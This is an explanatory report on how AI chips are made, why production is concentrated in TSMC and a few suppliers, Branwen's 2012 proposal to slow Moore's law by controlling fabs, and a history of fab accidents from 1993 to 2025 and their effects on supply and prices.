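# Shutting down chip fabrication and cutting off new AI compute: how hard it is, and whether hardware limits AI progress

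## How AI chips are made, and why so few factories can make them

An AI chip is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Factories called fabs make these chips by printing circuits onto silicon wafers. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) runs the fabs that make nearly all AI chips. Because fabs are harder to copy than software, some people have proposed slowing AI, or controlling who develops it, by controlling the fabs and their suppliers.

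Whether that could work depends on three separate questions: whether anyone can stop chip production, whether stopping it would slow AI progress, and whether governments could use their hold on production to decide which AI projects go ahead and under what conditions. The answers can differ, since a factory fire stops production but gives nobody any control, while an export ban may give a government some control over a rival even if every factory stays open.

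### From a design to a wafer of chips

Nvidia sells processors for data centers but owns no fab. Its engineers specify what a chip should do, then use electronic design automation software to turn the specification into a map of the physical circuit. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The engineers draw the map to fit one manufacturing process, using a "process design kit" that the fab gives them. If that fab closed, much of the design work would have to be redone before a rival's fab could make the chip.

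Quite a few companies can design AI chips. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Google came second by volume, ahead of Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei. Google has long developed its TPU chips with Broadcom, and Amazon's chip unit gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's methodology.

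The fab turns the map into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. It buys its wafers from outside suppliers, the largest of which are Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan. They grow very pure silicon in furnaces, slice it into discs 300 millimeters across and polish them. At the fab, one machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the coating, and a developer washes part of it away, leaving gaps. Etching tools cut into the material under the gaps, and another machine strips off the remaining photoresist. Deposition tools then add a film of insulator, metal or semiconductor, and the cycle repeats with a new mask. Between these steps, other machines clean the wafer, grind it flat and implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts. The early rounds form the transistors and the later ones wire them together.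 The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

A fab can buy etching and deposition tools from a few companies, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. But only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for a chip's finest layers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers for the previous generation of machines, which allows much finer lines. Each EUV machine weighs about 165 tons.

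The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node, and the leading-edge nodes are the newest, with the densest transistors. In 2026 these are the "3 nm" and "2 nm" classes, though the names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor. AI processors were moving from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026).

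TSMC's market share depends on which companies and chips are counted. In the third quarter of 2026, it took 75 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue, compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. TrendForce's figure for the second quarter, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), is within a point of Counterpoint's for the same quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects only 44 percent for the year, but his market also includes companies that manufacture their own chips. These figures cover all chips, including those for phones and cars. TSMC's share of AI chips is much higher. Epoch AI says nearly the entire world supply passes through TSMC, whether the designer is Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. The main exception is Huawei, which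 US export controls cut off from TSMC and which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

Intel and Samsung can also work at this level. Both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that TSMC's first would not arrive until the third quarter. Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor. Making large AI chips by the millions is harder, for reasons explained below.

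### Memory, packaging and the server

A saw cuts the finished wafer into chips, or dies, and testing machines (mostly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States) pick out the ones that work. A working die still cannot do much without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data quickly enough. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips with vertical connections running through them, placed right beside the processor.

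Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea held 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent (figures rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026. Before either company had published its results, the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that quarter's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as reported by Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

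Although their shares change quickly, the three suppliers can't fully replace one another at current volumes. TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy from all three for Rubin, its new generation of chips, partly because no single supplier could meet demand.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to Zeng, and Nvidia alone has booked over half of the company's capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Other firms offer similar packaging. SPIL and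 Amkor have taken on customers that TSMC could not serve, and Intel's method, EMIB, links dies through small silicon bridges instead of a large interposer. DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that "CoWoS-like" processes would make up 28 percent of world capacity in 2026, so TSMC seems to dominate packaging less than it dominates production of the processors themselves.

After final tests, some at extreme temperatures and voltages, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the chips in servers. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A working data center also needs network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four big designers cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, excluding all of this other equipment.

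ASML is the only outright single supplier in this chain, though TSMC comes close for AI processors and dominates packaging. AI companies could make up for a shortage of processor dies more easily than a shortage of packaging. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. (Logic dies are the processors, and "advanced" here means TSMC's 3 to 5 nm processes, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.) If some leading-edge fabs closed, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the output of the rest, but they would have almost nobody to outbid for packaging. Memory falls somewhere in between, since manufacturers can convert lines between HBM and ordinary memory. Kwon reports that SK hynix moved some capacity from HBM to ordinary memory in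 2026 after its newest HBM was delayed.

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, and packaging 15 percent. The logic die, which gets most of the public attention, made up 13 or 14 percent.

### Why so few companies can do it

Few factories can make AI chips partly because a company must spend so much before it sells anything. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) estimates that a state-of-the-art fab costs up to $20 billion, including the research behind its process. At that cost, a company that sells a million wafers must recover $20,000 on each, while a rival that sells only 100,000 must recover $200,000. The company with the most customers can therefore charge less or invest more. As each generation has become more expensive, smaller companies have dropped out or now only design chips.

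Intel and Samsung have spent heavily too, so money doesn't fully explain why so few factories can make AI chips. The other large factor is yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that come out free of defects. A chip is made in a sequence of steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin it. As an invented example, suppose a chip needs 500 steps to go right. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the yield is about 61 percent (0.999 to the 500th power). At 99.99 percent per step, the yield rises to 95 percent, and at 99 percent it falls below 1 percent.

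Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are bigger. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every ten square centimeters of wafer, a phone chip of one square centimeter yields 90 percent, while an AI processor of eight square centimeters, roughly the size of a large one today, yields 45 percent. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits and splitting a processor into smaller dies, but a fab that is good enough for phone chips may still be uneconomic for AI chips. Even a speck of dust is much larger than the features of a modern circuit and can spoil a chip, as Prospect points out. The Stanford review describes clean-room air as having a thousand times fewer particles than the air of a hospital operating room.

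A fab raises its yield largely by making chips. Engineers run wafers, find out which step caused which fault, adjust it and run more, a process economists call learning by doing. A fab with many orders gets more practice, and the better yield brings in further orders. Samsung's recent record fits this pattern. It had a 2 nm chip on sale before TSMC, yet its share of contract chipmaking slipped from 6.9 to 6.4 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Counterpoint Research names better 2 nm yield as the key to winning orders. TSMC's share meanwhile rose from 65 percent in mid-2024 to 75 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because Counterpoint measures revenue, not learning, and customers may have other reasons to stay with TSMC.

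Much of what engineers learn in this way is never written down in a manual or a patent. It is in the settings of particular machines and the memories of the people who run them, which makes it hard to buy or copy. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, what he would do in Xi Jinping's place to catch up. Jon Y answered offhand that he would contact Chinese nationals who have family back home and ask them for their "recipes" and suppliers.

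### Why stopping the factories leaves the chips running

Chips last for years, so it matters whether "compute" (computing power) refers to the stock or the flow. The stock is all the AI chips in existence, roughly 20 million by late 2025, and the flow is what factories add in a given period. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state either quantity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same rated speed.

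If a company had 1,000 chips and was receiving 100 more every month, closing the fab on 1 January would not immediately reduce the computing it could do. At the end of the year it would still have 1,000 chips, less a few that had broken, instead of 2,200. With the fab open, it would have averaged about 1,600 chips over the year, so a full year without production would reduce that year's computing by a little under two fifths.

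The real figures are close to this. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the stock grows at the same rate and no chips wear out, a complete stop has no effect at first, but it removes about 39 percent of the computing that would otherwise have taken place in the first year and about 76 percent in the second. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Old chips fall behind because newer ones are better value, so without newer chips people would presumably keep the old ones going for longer.

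The same reasoning applies further up the supply chain. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chipmakers could keep printing chips on the machines they already have for as long as they could get parts and service. Chip production would continue but grow more slowly.

Using chips to control AI also requires a government to know who holds them and be able to withhold them from some users but not others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, chips can be kept from particular buyers, computing power is easy to measure, and few companies make the chips. This approach is called compute governance. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) supports it but also describes its limits.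 Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, although the most capable models will probably remain limited to a few developers as long as extra compute keeps improving results. Some powerful systems also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4 to train, so a compute limit high enough to allow harmless projects of that size would also allow a dangerous one.

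## The 2012 proposal to slow Moore's law by regulating chip factories

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades each transistor also got cheaper, so buyers came to expect far more computing for the same money every few years. In 2012 the independent writer Gwern Branwen asked, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, whether governments could slow this progress by controlling the fabs, and so influence which kind of advanced AI came first. His argument has four steps:

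1. The pace of hardware progress affects which kinds of AI people can build, and when.
2. A few companies make most of the world's chips, in a small number of enormous factories.
3. States could close or destroy those factories, but small groups such as terrorists could not.
4. States could therefore steer the pace of Moore's law.

Branwen did not recommend the plan. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices, and he thought any delay to economic growth causes deaths. He left it to others to show that the benefits justified these harms, and asked only whether the plan could work.

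Moore's law had held for about sixty years, but nobody had tried to stop it in that time. The main chipmaking countries had seen no major war at home, and the US government had subsidized chip research to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. We therefore can't infer much from that record about how the industry would cope with hostile governments. Such governments could target research, and manufacturers would then find a few more savings before stalling. If they targeted the fabs instead, engineers would keep inventing better chips, but companies could make them only in small, expensive batches.

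### What the delay was for

Branwen originally wanted to know whether slower hardware could delay whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Some people considered emulated minds untrustworthy and dangerous, and might have preferred AI written from scratch to arrive first.

Emulation seemed to need little new theory but a great deal of computing. Branwen used estimates ranging from 10^18 operations per second, if a coarse model of groups of neurons is enough, to 10^43, if the software must follow single molecules. Supercomputers would reach the first figure by 2019 and the second by 2111. AI written from scratch might need much less computing, because programmers could find more efficient methods than evolution did. Slower progress in hardware would therefore make AI written from scratch more likely to arrive before emulation, while slower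 progress in mathematics and software would favor emulation.

That range is so wide that it seriously weakens the plan. A slowdown that began in 2012 would have had about seven years to make a difference on the low estimate and a century on the high one. The division between the two routes has also held up poorly. Programmers did build the leading AI systems of 2026 from scratch, but training them took huge numbers of chips, so a successful campaign against fabs would probably have held back the kind of AI that Branwen expected it to favor. This strengthens his first premise, that hardware affects AI, but not the way he applied it.

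Anthony Berglas had the simpler aim of delaying all advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he proposed a ban on making faster computers. He reasoned that a machine as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, and that each version would be better at producing the next. A small team anywhere might write the first such program, and he saw no way to prevent that. But he thought chip production could be controlled, because it takes large investments, many kinds of specialist and very precise machinery. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which governments control because making a bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has the plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

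Berglas saw that a ban on new chips might come too late. Desktop computers of the time understood speech almost as well as people, and he guessed that this task uses well over 0.01 percent of the human brain. If so, a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match the whole brain, and engineers could soon build one. So ideally he wanted governments to destroy existing processors as well, and to limit new ones to about the power of a 1990 desktop (10 megahertz and one megabyte of memory). He thought such computers would still run nearly every useful program except games with elaborate graphics.

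Stopping production of new chips has this problem when so many already exist, and Berglas's remedy is extremely drastic. He later gave up on the idea. Branwen, who found the paper only after writing his own essay, says in a footnote that Berglas no longer believes anyone can effectively restrict hardware.

### Why Branwen expected the fabs to stay few

Branwen thought the chip industry couldn't get around regulation of a handful of big factories by building many small ones, because the economics so strongly favored big ones.

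Part of his evidence was the rising price of a fab. Moore's second law, also called Rock's law after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that this price (or the price of the tools inside) doubles every three or four years. Branwen collected figures for many fabs and has added newer ones since 2012:

| Year | Factory | Cost at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | New fab | $1.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
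| 2004 | New fab | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2007 | New fab | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 2010 | New fab | $5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | over $9.3 billion | over $14.2 billion |
| 2017 (estimate) | Fab able to make 5 nm chips | $14–18 billion | $19–24 billion |
| 2028 (planned) | TSMC's "1 nm" node | over $32 billion | |

For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

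The "law" was never very exact. Under the four-year version, a fab should have cost $5 billion in the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. The firm VLSI Research, in an estimate Branwen quotes, put the actual price in 2003 at about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. The journalist who reported the estimate added that the price of a fab matters less than the value of what it makes. A $100 billion fab would be a good investment if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a competing $10 billion fab, provided somebody could raise the money.

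Branwen's other reason was learning by doing, which he calls the experience curve. His example was the computer built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the 1940s. More than half of its 3,474 vacuum tubes were 6J6s, a cheap mass-market type. The engineers had learned that tubes from large production runs were often more reliable than premium tubes sold for their long life. IBM, meanwhile, had set up a plant to make special computer tubes at a much higher cost.

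Branwen concluded from this that even if regulation scattered production among many small fabs, progress would still slow as the regulators wanted, because the chips would be worse and more expensive. That seems right if the regulators only want delay. If they also want to know who is getting the chips, a hundred small fabs would be much harder to monitor than three large ones.

### Hiding a fab, or burying it

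A fab would probably be hard to build in secret. One Intel fab has 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. A fab can contain more than 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water and draw around 60 megawatts of power. To build another of its fabs, Intel planned on 10.5 million hours of construction work and brought in the world's largest land-based crane in about 250 truckloads.

Branwen compared this with things that people do make illegally, none of which is nearly as complicated as a modern processor. Drug laboratories are small and use processes that are often a century old. Counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories, which make extra goods when they are supposed to be idle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas, but when it tried to manufacture a thousand assault rifles of a famously simple design, it produced only one that worked.

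The essay's closest example of a private fab belonged to the US National Security Agency, at Fort Meade in Maryland. Around 2000 it was processing about 1,000 wafers a month, mostly to make old components that commercial firms no longer wanted to produce. Only about 15 percent of its large chips worked. A government can evidently keep a small fab running for its own purposes, but this one was far behind the leading edge, and the agency wasn't trying to catch up.

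A state that defied an international ban might build its fab in the open and protect it. Norwegian experience with underground power stations suggests that building a plant underground adds only about 25 percent to its cost, but protection against the heaviest bombs requires far more rock. Branwen used Cheyenne Mountain, the American command center in Colorado, as his model for this level of protection. It would have cost about $18 billion to duplicate in 1997 and is smaller than a modern fab might need. He put the extra cost of hardening a fab at between $5 billion and more than $125 billion. He says he based these figures on the price of TSMC's Fab 15, but they imply a fab costing $20 billion or more, about twice the price he gives for it elsewhere. Even allowing for this error, full protection would cost several times as much as the fab.

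### Who could do it, and who would

Branwen argued at length that terrorists could not slow Moore's law and would be foolish to try. Some early readers still took the essay for a call to sabotage, so he changed the title and stated near the beginning that terrorism would not work.

Fabs are large and stand apart from other buildings, so guarding them costs little compared with building them. If outside power supplies proved vulnerable, owners could install their own generators for at most about $420 million, roughly 2 percent of the price of a $20 billion fab. A group that managed to damage fabs in one country would delay progress by years rather than decades, since companies would rebuild elsewhere and expand their remaining fabs.

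Branwen also doubted that such a group could hold together. Terrorist organizations rarely achieve their stated aims, and this one would have little to offer its members, because success would mean only that computers did not get faster. Among the many people who worry about AI, those who turn to violence will tend to be the ones who most overestimate the danger or the benefits of acting, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Anyone who is alone in thinking an attack justified therefore has good reason to suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

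Branwen thought that states could delay AI by attacking fabs, even though terrorists could not, because states have armies and can keep up a policy for years. But he was almost certain that no state would do it, and he cited the early Cold War as evidence. The United States alone had nuclear weapons then, and it expected the Soviet Union to have them within a decade. Some Americans proposed a preventive strike or an ultimatum, but the government did neither, even though the danger was plain and the enemy was Stalin. Branwen thought the case for attacking fabs to delay AI was much weaker.

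No government is known to have used force to slow Moore's law since then. This only mildly supports Branwen's forecast that none would, because for most of those years few governments saw advanced AI as a threat large enough to justify it. The forecast also weakens the argument that states can steer Moore's law, since that argument relies on their ability to use force. Without force, states would have to regulate by agreement, which needs the consent of the countries that own the fabs.

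He considered it unlikely that China would agree, because its government depends on economic growth, tends to see international agreements as rules written by and for the West, and believes it may do whatever Western countries did while getting rich. Chip companies would also be powerful enough to defend themselves in Beijing. China's agreement wasn't yet needed in 2012, since every leading-edge fab was in the United States or an allied country. But the architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, expected to match Intel by about 2031, and by then the leading fabs might be on the Chinese mainland. When the United States began restricting Chinese chipmaking in 2022, it used export controls, which don't need China's consent.

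### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Branwen cited nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can hold back a technology. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1964, but Branwen counted eight in 2012. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. New nuclear states also tended to build crude weapons. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped them greatly, but they lacked the practical know-how behind the best American and Russian designs.

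He added that slowing Moore's law is a less demanding goal than nuclear nonproliferation, because governments would only have to prevent chips better than any that exist, rather than keep countries from building what others built decades ago. He imagined North Korea trying to follow a Moore's law for bombs, doubling their power every 18 months. If it started at 50 kilotons, it would have to match the largest bomb ever tested after ten doublings, or 15 years, and then surpass it.

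The comparison between bombs and chips is vivid but rather unfair. The United States and Russia voluntarily stopped increasing the size of their bombs because they had no use for bigger ones, whereas buyers have so far wanted every faster chip.

Readers who debated the essay with Branwen online mostly accepted its engineering claims but disputed its politics. One argued that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty had worked because it suited powerful countries. Five countries could keep their weapons while all others were asked to go without, and several of the countries best able to build a bomb were already under American protection. A treaty against better chips, the reader argued, would hurt every country that signed it, as cuts in carbon emissions do. The reader also doubted that the United States could coerce even Taiwan, which might respond by seeking protection under China's nuclear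 arsenal.

Branwen replied that experts had been just as sure that nonproliferation would fail. He also thought that the temptation to cheat was smaller than it looked. Chips are easy to sell and ship, so most of the benefit goes to whoever uses them, whereas a country that builds a bomb keeps it. And a country that cheated without foreign suppliers would need decades just to reach the existing leading edge. This is a good technical answer, but it doesn't explain why the countries with the best fabs would sign. When another reader objected that no government would willingly hold back its own technology, Branwen answered that he had made most of the reader's points himself.

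Branwen had suggested that a company might not survive the loss of one or two fabs. One reader replied that bankruptcies would not stop Moore's law, because new investors would build fabs as long as they expected a decent return, and only repeated disruption would deter them. Another reader thought customers would accept chips at ten times the price. Branwen disagreed, noting that the most expensive Intel processor he could find in a shop cost about $1,050. The second reader has turned out to be closer to right, at least for AI, since a single AI chip now sells for many times that amount and manufacturers still can't meet demand.

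### How the forecasts look in 2026

Branwen wrote that the price of a leading-edge fab might pass $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s, but prices are not rising fast enough for that. In 2026 dollars, his figures rise by about 11 percent a year between 1998 and 2012, but the increase from then to the $32 billion or more that TSMC plans for a fab in 2028 is only about 5 percent a year. At the slower rate, a fab would reach $100 billion around 2050, though this estimate is rough, partly because the fabs differ in size. The version of Moore's second law in which fab costs double every three years gives a figure that is clearly too high. Starting from the $3 billion that the investor Steve Jurvetson quoted for a fab in 2004, it predicts $768 billion by 2028.

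Branwen was more accurate about the concentration of chipmaking in fewer companies. A 2012 slide he reproduced shows 20 manufacturers at the older 130 nm node and five at 22 or 20 nm. By 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were competing in the 2 nm class. Few people in 2012 could have said which companies would remain. Intel argued that only a company with about $9 billion in yearly revenue could afford to keep building fabs, and the *Financial Times* listed five that qualified: Intel, Samsung, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics. The list left out TSMC, although by Branwen's figures its revenue was already $14 billion in 2010.

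He also gave little attention to the companies that supply the fabs. The essay treats lithography machines as an expense, at $40 million each in 2009. ASML has since become the only maker of EUV machines, which makes it an even narrower point of control than the fabs he proposed to regulate.

Branwen thought that Moore's law might also end without government action, once new fabs stopped paying for themselves. Len Jelinek, an analyst at iSuppli, had predicted that it would stop driving mass production from 2014, at around 20 nm, because companies would never earn back the cost of the tools. He was wrong, since today's AI chips are made on much newer nodes. A consultant whom Branwen cites made a narrower claim, that each transistor circuit would cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. The arrival of smaller nodes doesn't refute that, because customers may be willing to pay more per transistor for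 a chip that does more work with the same electricity.

The economic model that Branwen cites, by Rupp and Selberherr (2011), predicted that Moore's law would slow rather than end. It assumes that the price of a fab can rise quickly until it reaches a fixed share of the world's yearly output, and after that only as fast as output. With a limit of 0.01 percent, growth in the number of transistors per chip would begin to slow in 2015, and with 0.03 percent, around 2025. In a world economy of roughly $120 trillion, those limits are $12 billion and $36 billion. The most expensive fabs already cost more than the lower limit and are approaching the higher one. Their price has risen more slowly since 2012, though still faster than the world economy.

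## Accidents that stopped chip and disk factories, 1993 to 2025

Branwen also cites factory accidents in *Slowing Moore's Law* as evidence that hardware progress is fragile. Most of his examples involve computer memory, either DRAM, which holds the data a computer is working on, or flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Later accidents also hit fabs that make processors, including TSMC's. In the table, recovery means the time until production was normal or nearly so.

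| Accident | Cause | Recovery | World output affected | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo resin plant, Japan, 1993 | Explosion | Restart after 5 months | About half of one packaging resin | Spot price of DRAM roughly doubled |
| Toshiba flash fabs, Japan, 2010 | Voltage drop of 0.07 seconds | 2.5 days | 2 to 7.5% of flash for two months (forecasts) | Small, brief rise forecast |
| Disk factories, Thailand, 2011 | Floods | About 11 months | A quarter of disk-making capacity | Up by about half, back after two years |
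| SK Hynix, China, 2013 | Fire | 3 to 6 months (estimate) | About 7% of DRAM | DRAM prices rose |
| Toshiba flash fabs, 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | 6 weeks | About 11% of flash for one quarter | Wafers up 15% in a month, most contracts still falling |
| Samsung, Texas, 2021 | Power cut in a freeze | About 6 weeks | Share unknown; 71,000 wafers | Unclear, chips already scarce |
| Renesas, Japan, 2021 | Fire | Restart after 4 weeks, full capacity after 14 | Share unknown; mostly car chips | Unclear, chips already scarce |
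| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake | 3 days | Small, mostly made up within the quarter | No clear effect |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | Days | Small; cost under 1% of a quarter's revenue | No clear effect |

### An explosion at a resin plant

On 4 July 1993, contaminants set off a runaway reaction in a solvent tank at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The explosion killed one person, injured three and caused 1.5 billion yen of damage, according to Wakakura and Tamura in *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*. The plant made an epoxy resin for the black plastic cases around chips. Sumitomo estimated that about 80 percent of all chips used it, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported at the time. Different makers' resins were much alike, and a price war in the late 1980s had left Sumitomo as the only major producer.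 It had put all its production in one factory to keep costs down.

Reports from 1993 mostly put the lost share of world supply at 60 percent, but Handy's *Fire at SK hynix Plant in Wuxi, China* gives more than 90 percent. The lower figure is much more likely. A few days after the explosion, the research firm Dataquest (1993) listed five Japanese makers, of which Sumitomo had 46 percent of annual production (7,500 of 16,300 tonnes) and 52 percent of capacity. Japanese firms supplied nearly the whole world, so Sumitomo's share can't have been far above half. Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, wrote twenty years later and also gets the year of the explosion wrong.

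Memory prices jumped anyway. A one-megabyte module that cost $33 at the start of one week sold for $65 to $72 soon afterward, according to Tech Monitor. Two months after the explosion, a Californian dealer told the Chicago Tribune that the average price had gone from $39 to $89 in four weeks (*Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic*). Big computer makers with long-term contracts paid only about $30 more per machine, while small ones had to add $100 to $150.

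The missing resin can't explain a rise that fast. Dataquest found that North American users had eight to ten weeks' supply in stock and Korean chipmakers about three months'. Handy says the industry found plenty of substitutes within a week. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* had reported a memory shortage and rising prices on 28 June 1993, before the accident, and buyers who were already nervous seem to have panicked. Some losses did follow later. The Los Angeles Times' *Trio-Tech's Earnings Dip Tied to Epoxy Shortage* describes a chip-testing company whose quarterly revenue fell 5 percent because its customers could not make their usual number of chips.

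One of Sumitomo's two production lines had survived largely undamaged, according to Tech Monitor, and the company resumed production by the start of December. Branwen noticed that memory prices stopped falling from about 1993 to 1997 and suggested that the explosion had a lasting effect. Handy agrees that memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995 but attributes this to other factors. Handy's explanation is more plausible, since the plant was closed for only five months.

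Dataquest also heard from industry sources that Japan's trade ministry had begun monitoring how companies used the resin, and that suppliers would serve Japanese customers first, then American and Korean ones. If this hearsay was true, the accident gave the government some influence over who could make chips, but only until supplies recovered.

### Power cuts at Toshiba's flash fabs

On 8 December 2010 a fault at a power plant's substation caused a voltage drop at Toshiba's flash fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Power outage at Toshiba NAND plant, analysts weigh impact* (2010). The drop lasted 0.07 seconds, but the backup systems could not handle it, and some of the machines stopped. Charette's *A 0.07-Second Power Problem at Toshiba Chip Plant* reports that Toshiba did not return to nearly full operation until the afternoon of 10 December.

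Toshiba warned that its shipments could be 20 percent lower for two months, which the *Wall Street Journal* said would mean 7.5 percent less flash worldwide. These were forecasts from the first few days, though Branwen gives them as actual losses. Objective Analysis thought Toshiba's figure was much too high, because only a small percentage of wafers are inside a machine at any moment. In StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba NAND Fab Suffers Power Outage Last Week*, it estimated that world supply would fall by 2 or 3 percent over the two months.

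The same assessment describes three accidents from 2007. An earthquake in Japan in March raised the price of flash memory from $5.40 to $8.30 a gigabyte, before it settled at $6.25. Another earthquake in Japan in July had no effect on prices. When Samsung lost power in August, prices rose 10 percent, but within a month flash was oversupplied, and over the next sixteen months the price fell to $0.80. How much an accident raises prices evidently depends a lot on whether buyers were already short of chips.

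On 15 June 2019 the power failed at Yokkaichi again, for 13 minutes, and disrupted all five of the site's fabs, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). The outage damaged equipment and unfinished wafers. It took until the end of July to get nearly all the equipment working normally again, according to Shilov's *Western Digital* (2019).

Western Digital, which shares the fabs' output with Toshiba, at first expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash (Western Digital, 2019). An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Shilov says this was believed to be half of the company's quarterly supply. In its annual report for 2020, Western Digital lowered the estimate to about 4 exabytes, which would be a third of its quarterly supply. The two partners together had about 32 percent of world flash revenue in the following quarter, so if Toshiba lost the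 same proportion, world output fell by around 11 percent for one quarter. Branwen puts the loss at about 16 percent, which matches this calculation if Western Digital lost 6 exabytes.

Even so, world flash shipments rose by nearly 15 percent that quarter, and Toshiba's by more than 20 percent, according to TrendForce's *3Q19 NAND Flash Revenue Grows 10% amidst Resurging Pre-Peak Season Demand* (2019). Manufacturers had large stocks to sell. Flash wafer prices rose more than 15 percent in July, but Yeh (2019), in *NAND Flash Contract Price Decline Shrinks in 3Q*, found that contract prices for finished products, which made up most of the market, still fell by 5 to 15 percent. Contract prices rose only in the fourth quarter, when the lost output caused a shortage, according to a TrendForce report reposted by TechPowerUp.

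Before the outage, Western Digital had been cutting production because there was too much flash on the market. It recorded charges of $264 million for this cut and $213 million for the outage.

### Fires, a freeze and earthquakes

In September 2013, a fire burned for about an hour and a half at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made almost one sixth of the world's DRAM (Wang 2013, *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*). SK Hynix was believed to have saved about half of the plant's production. People familiar with the equipment told Evertiq that restoring the other half could take three to six months.

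The Texas freeze of February 2021 shows that a fab can take weeks to recover even when it gets some warning. The power grid was failing, and the utility in Austin told large customers, including Samsung, to shut down. Samsung had time to protect its equipment and wafers, but its operations didn't return to normal until about the end of March. It told investors that the shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, or roughly $300 million.

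A month after the freeze, a fire damaged a fab in Naka, Japan, where Renesas made chips mostly for cars. Renesas restarted production in April and regained full capacity in late June. Carmakers were already short of chips in 2021, so it is hard to tell how much either accident added to prices.

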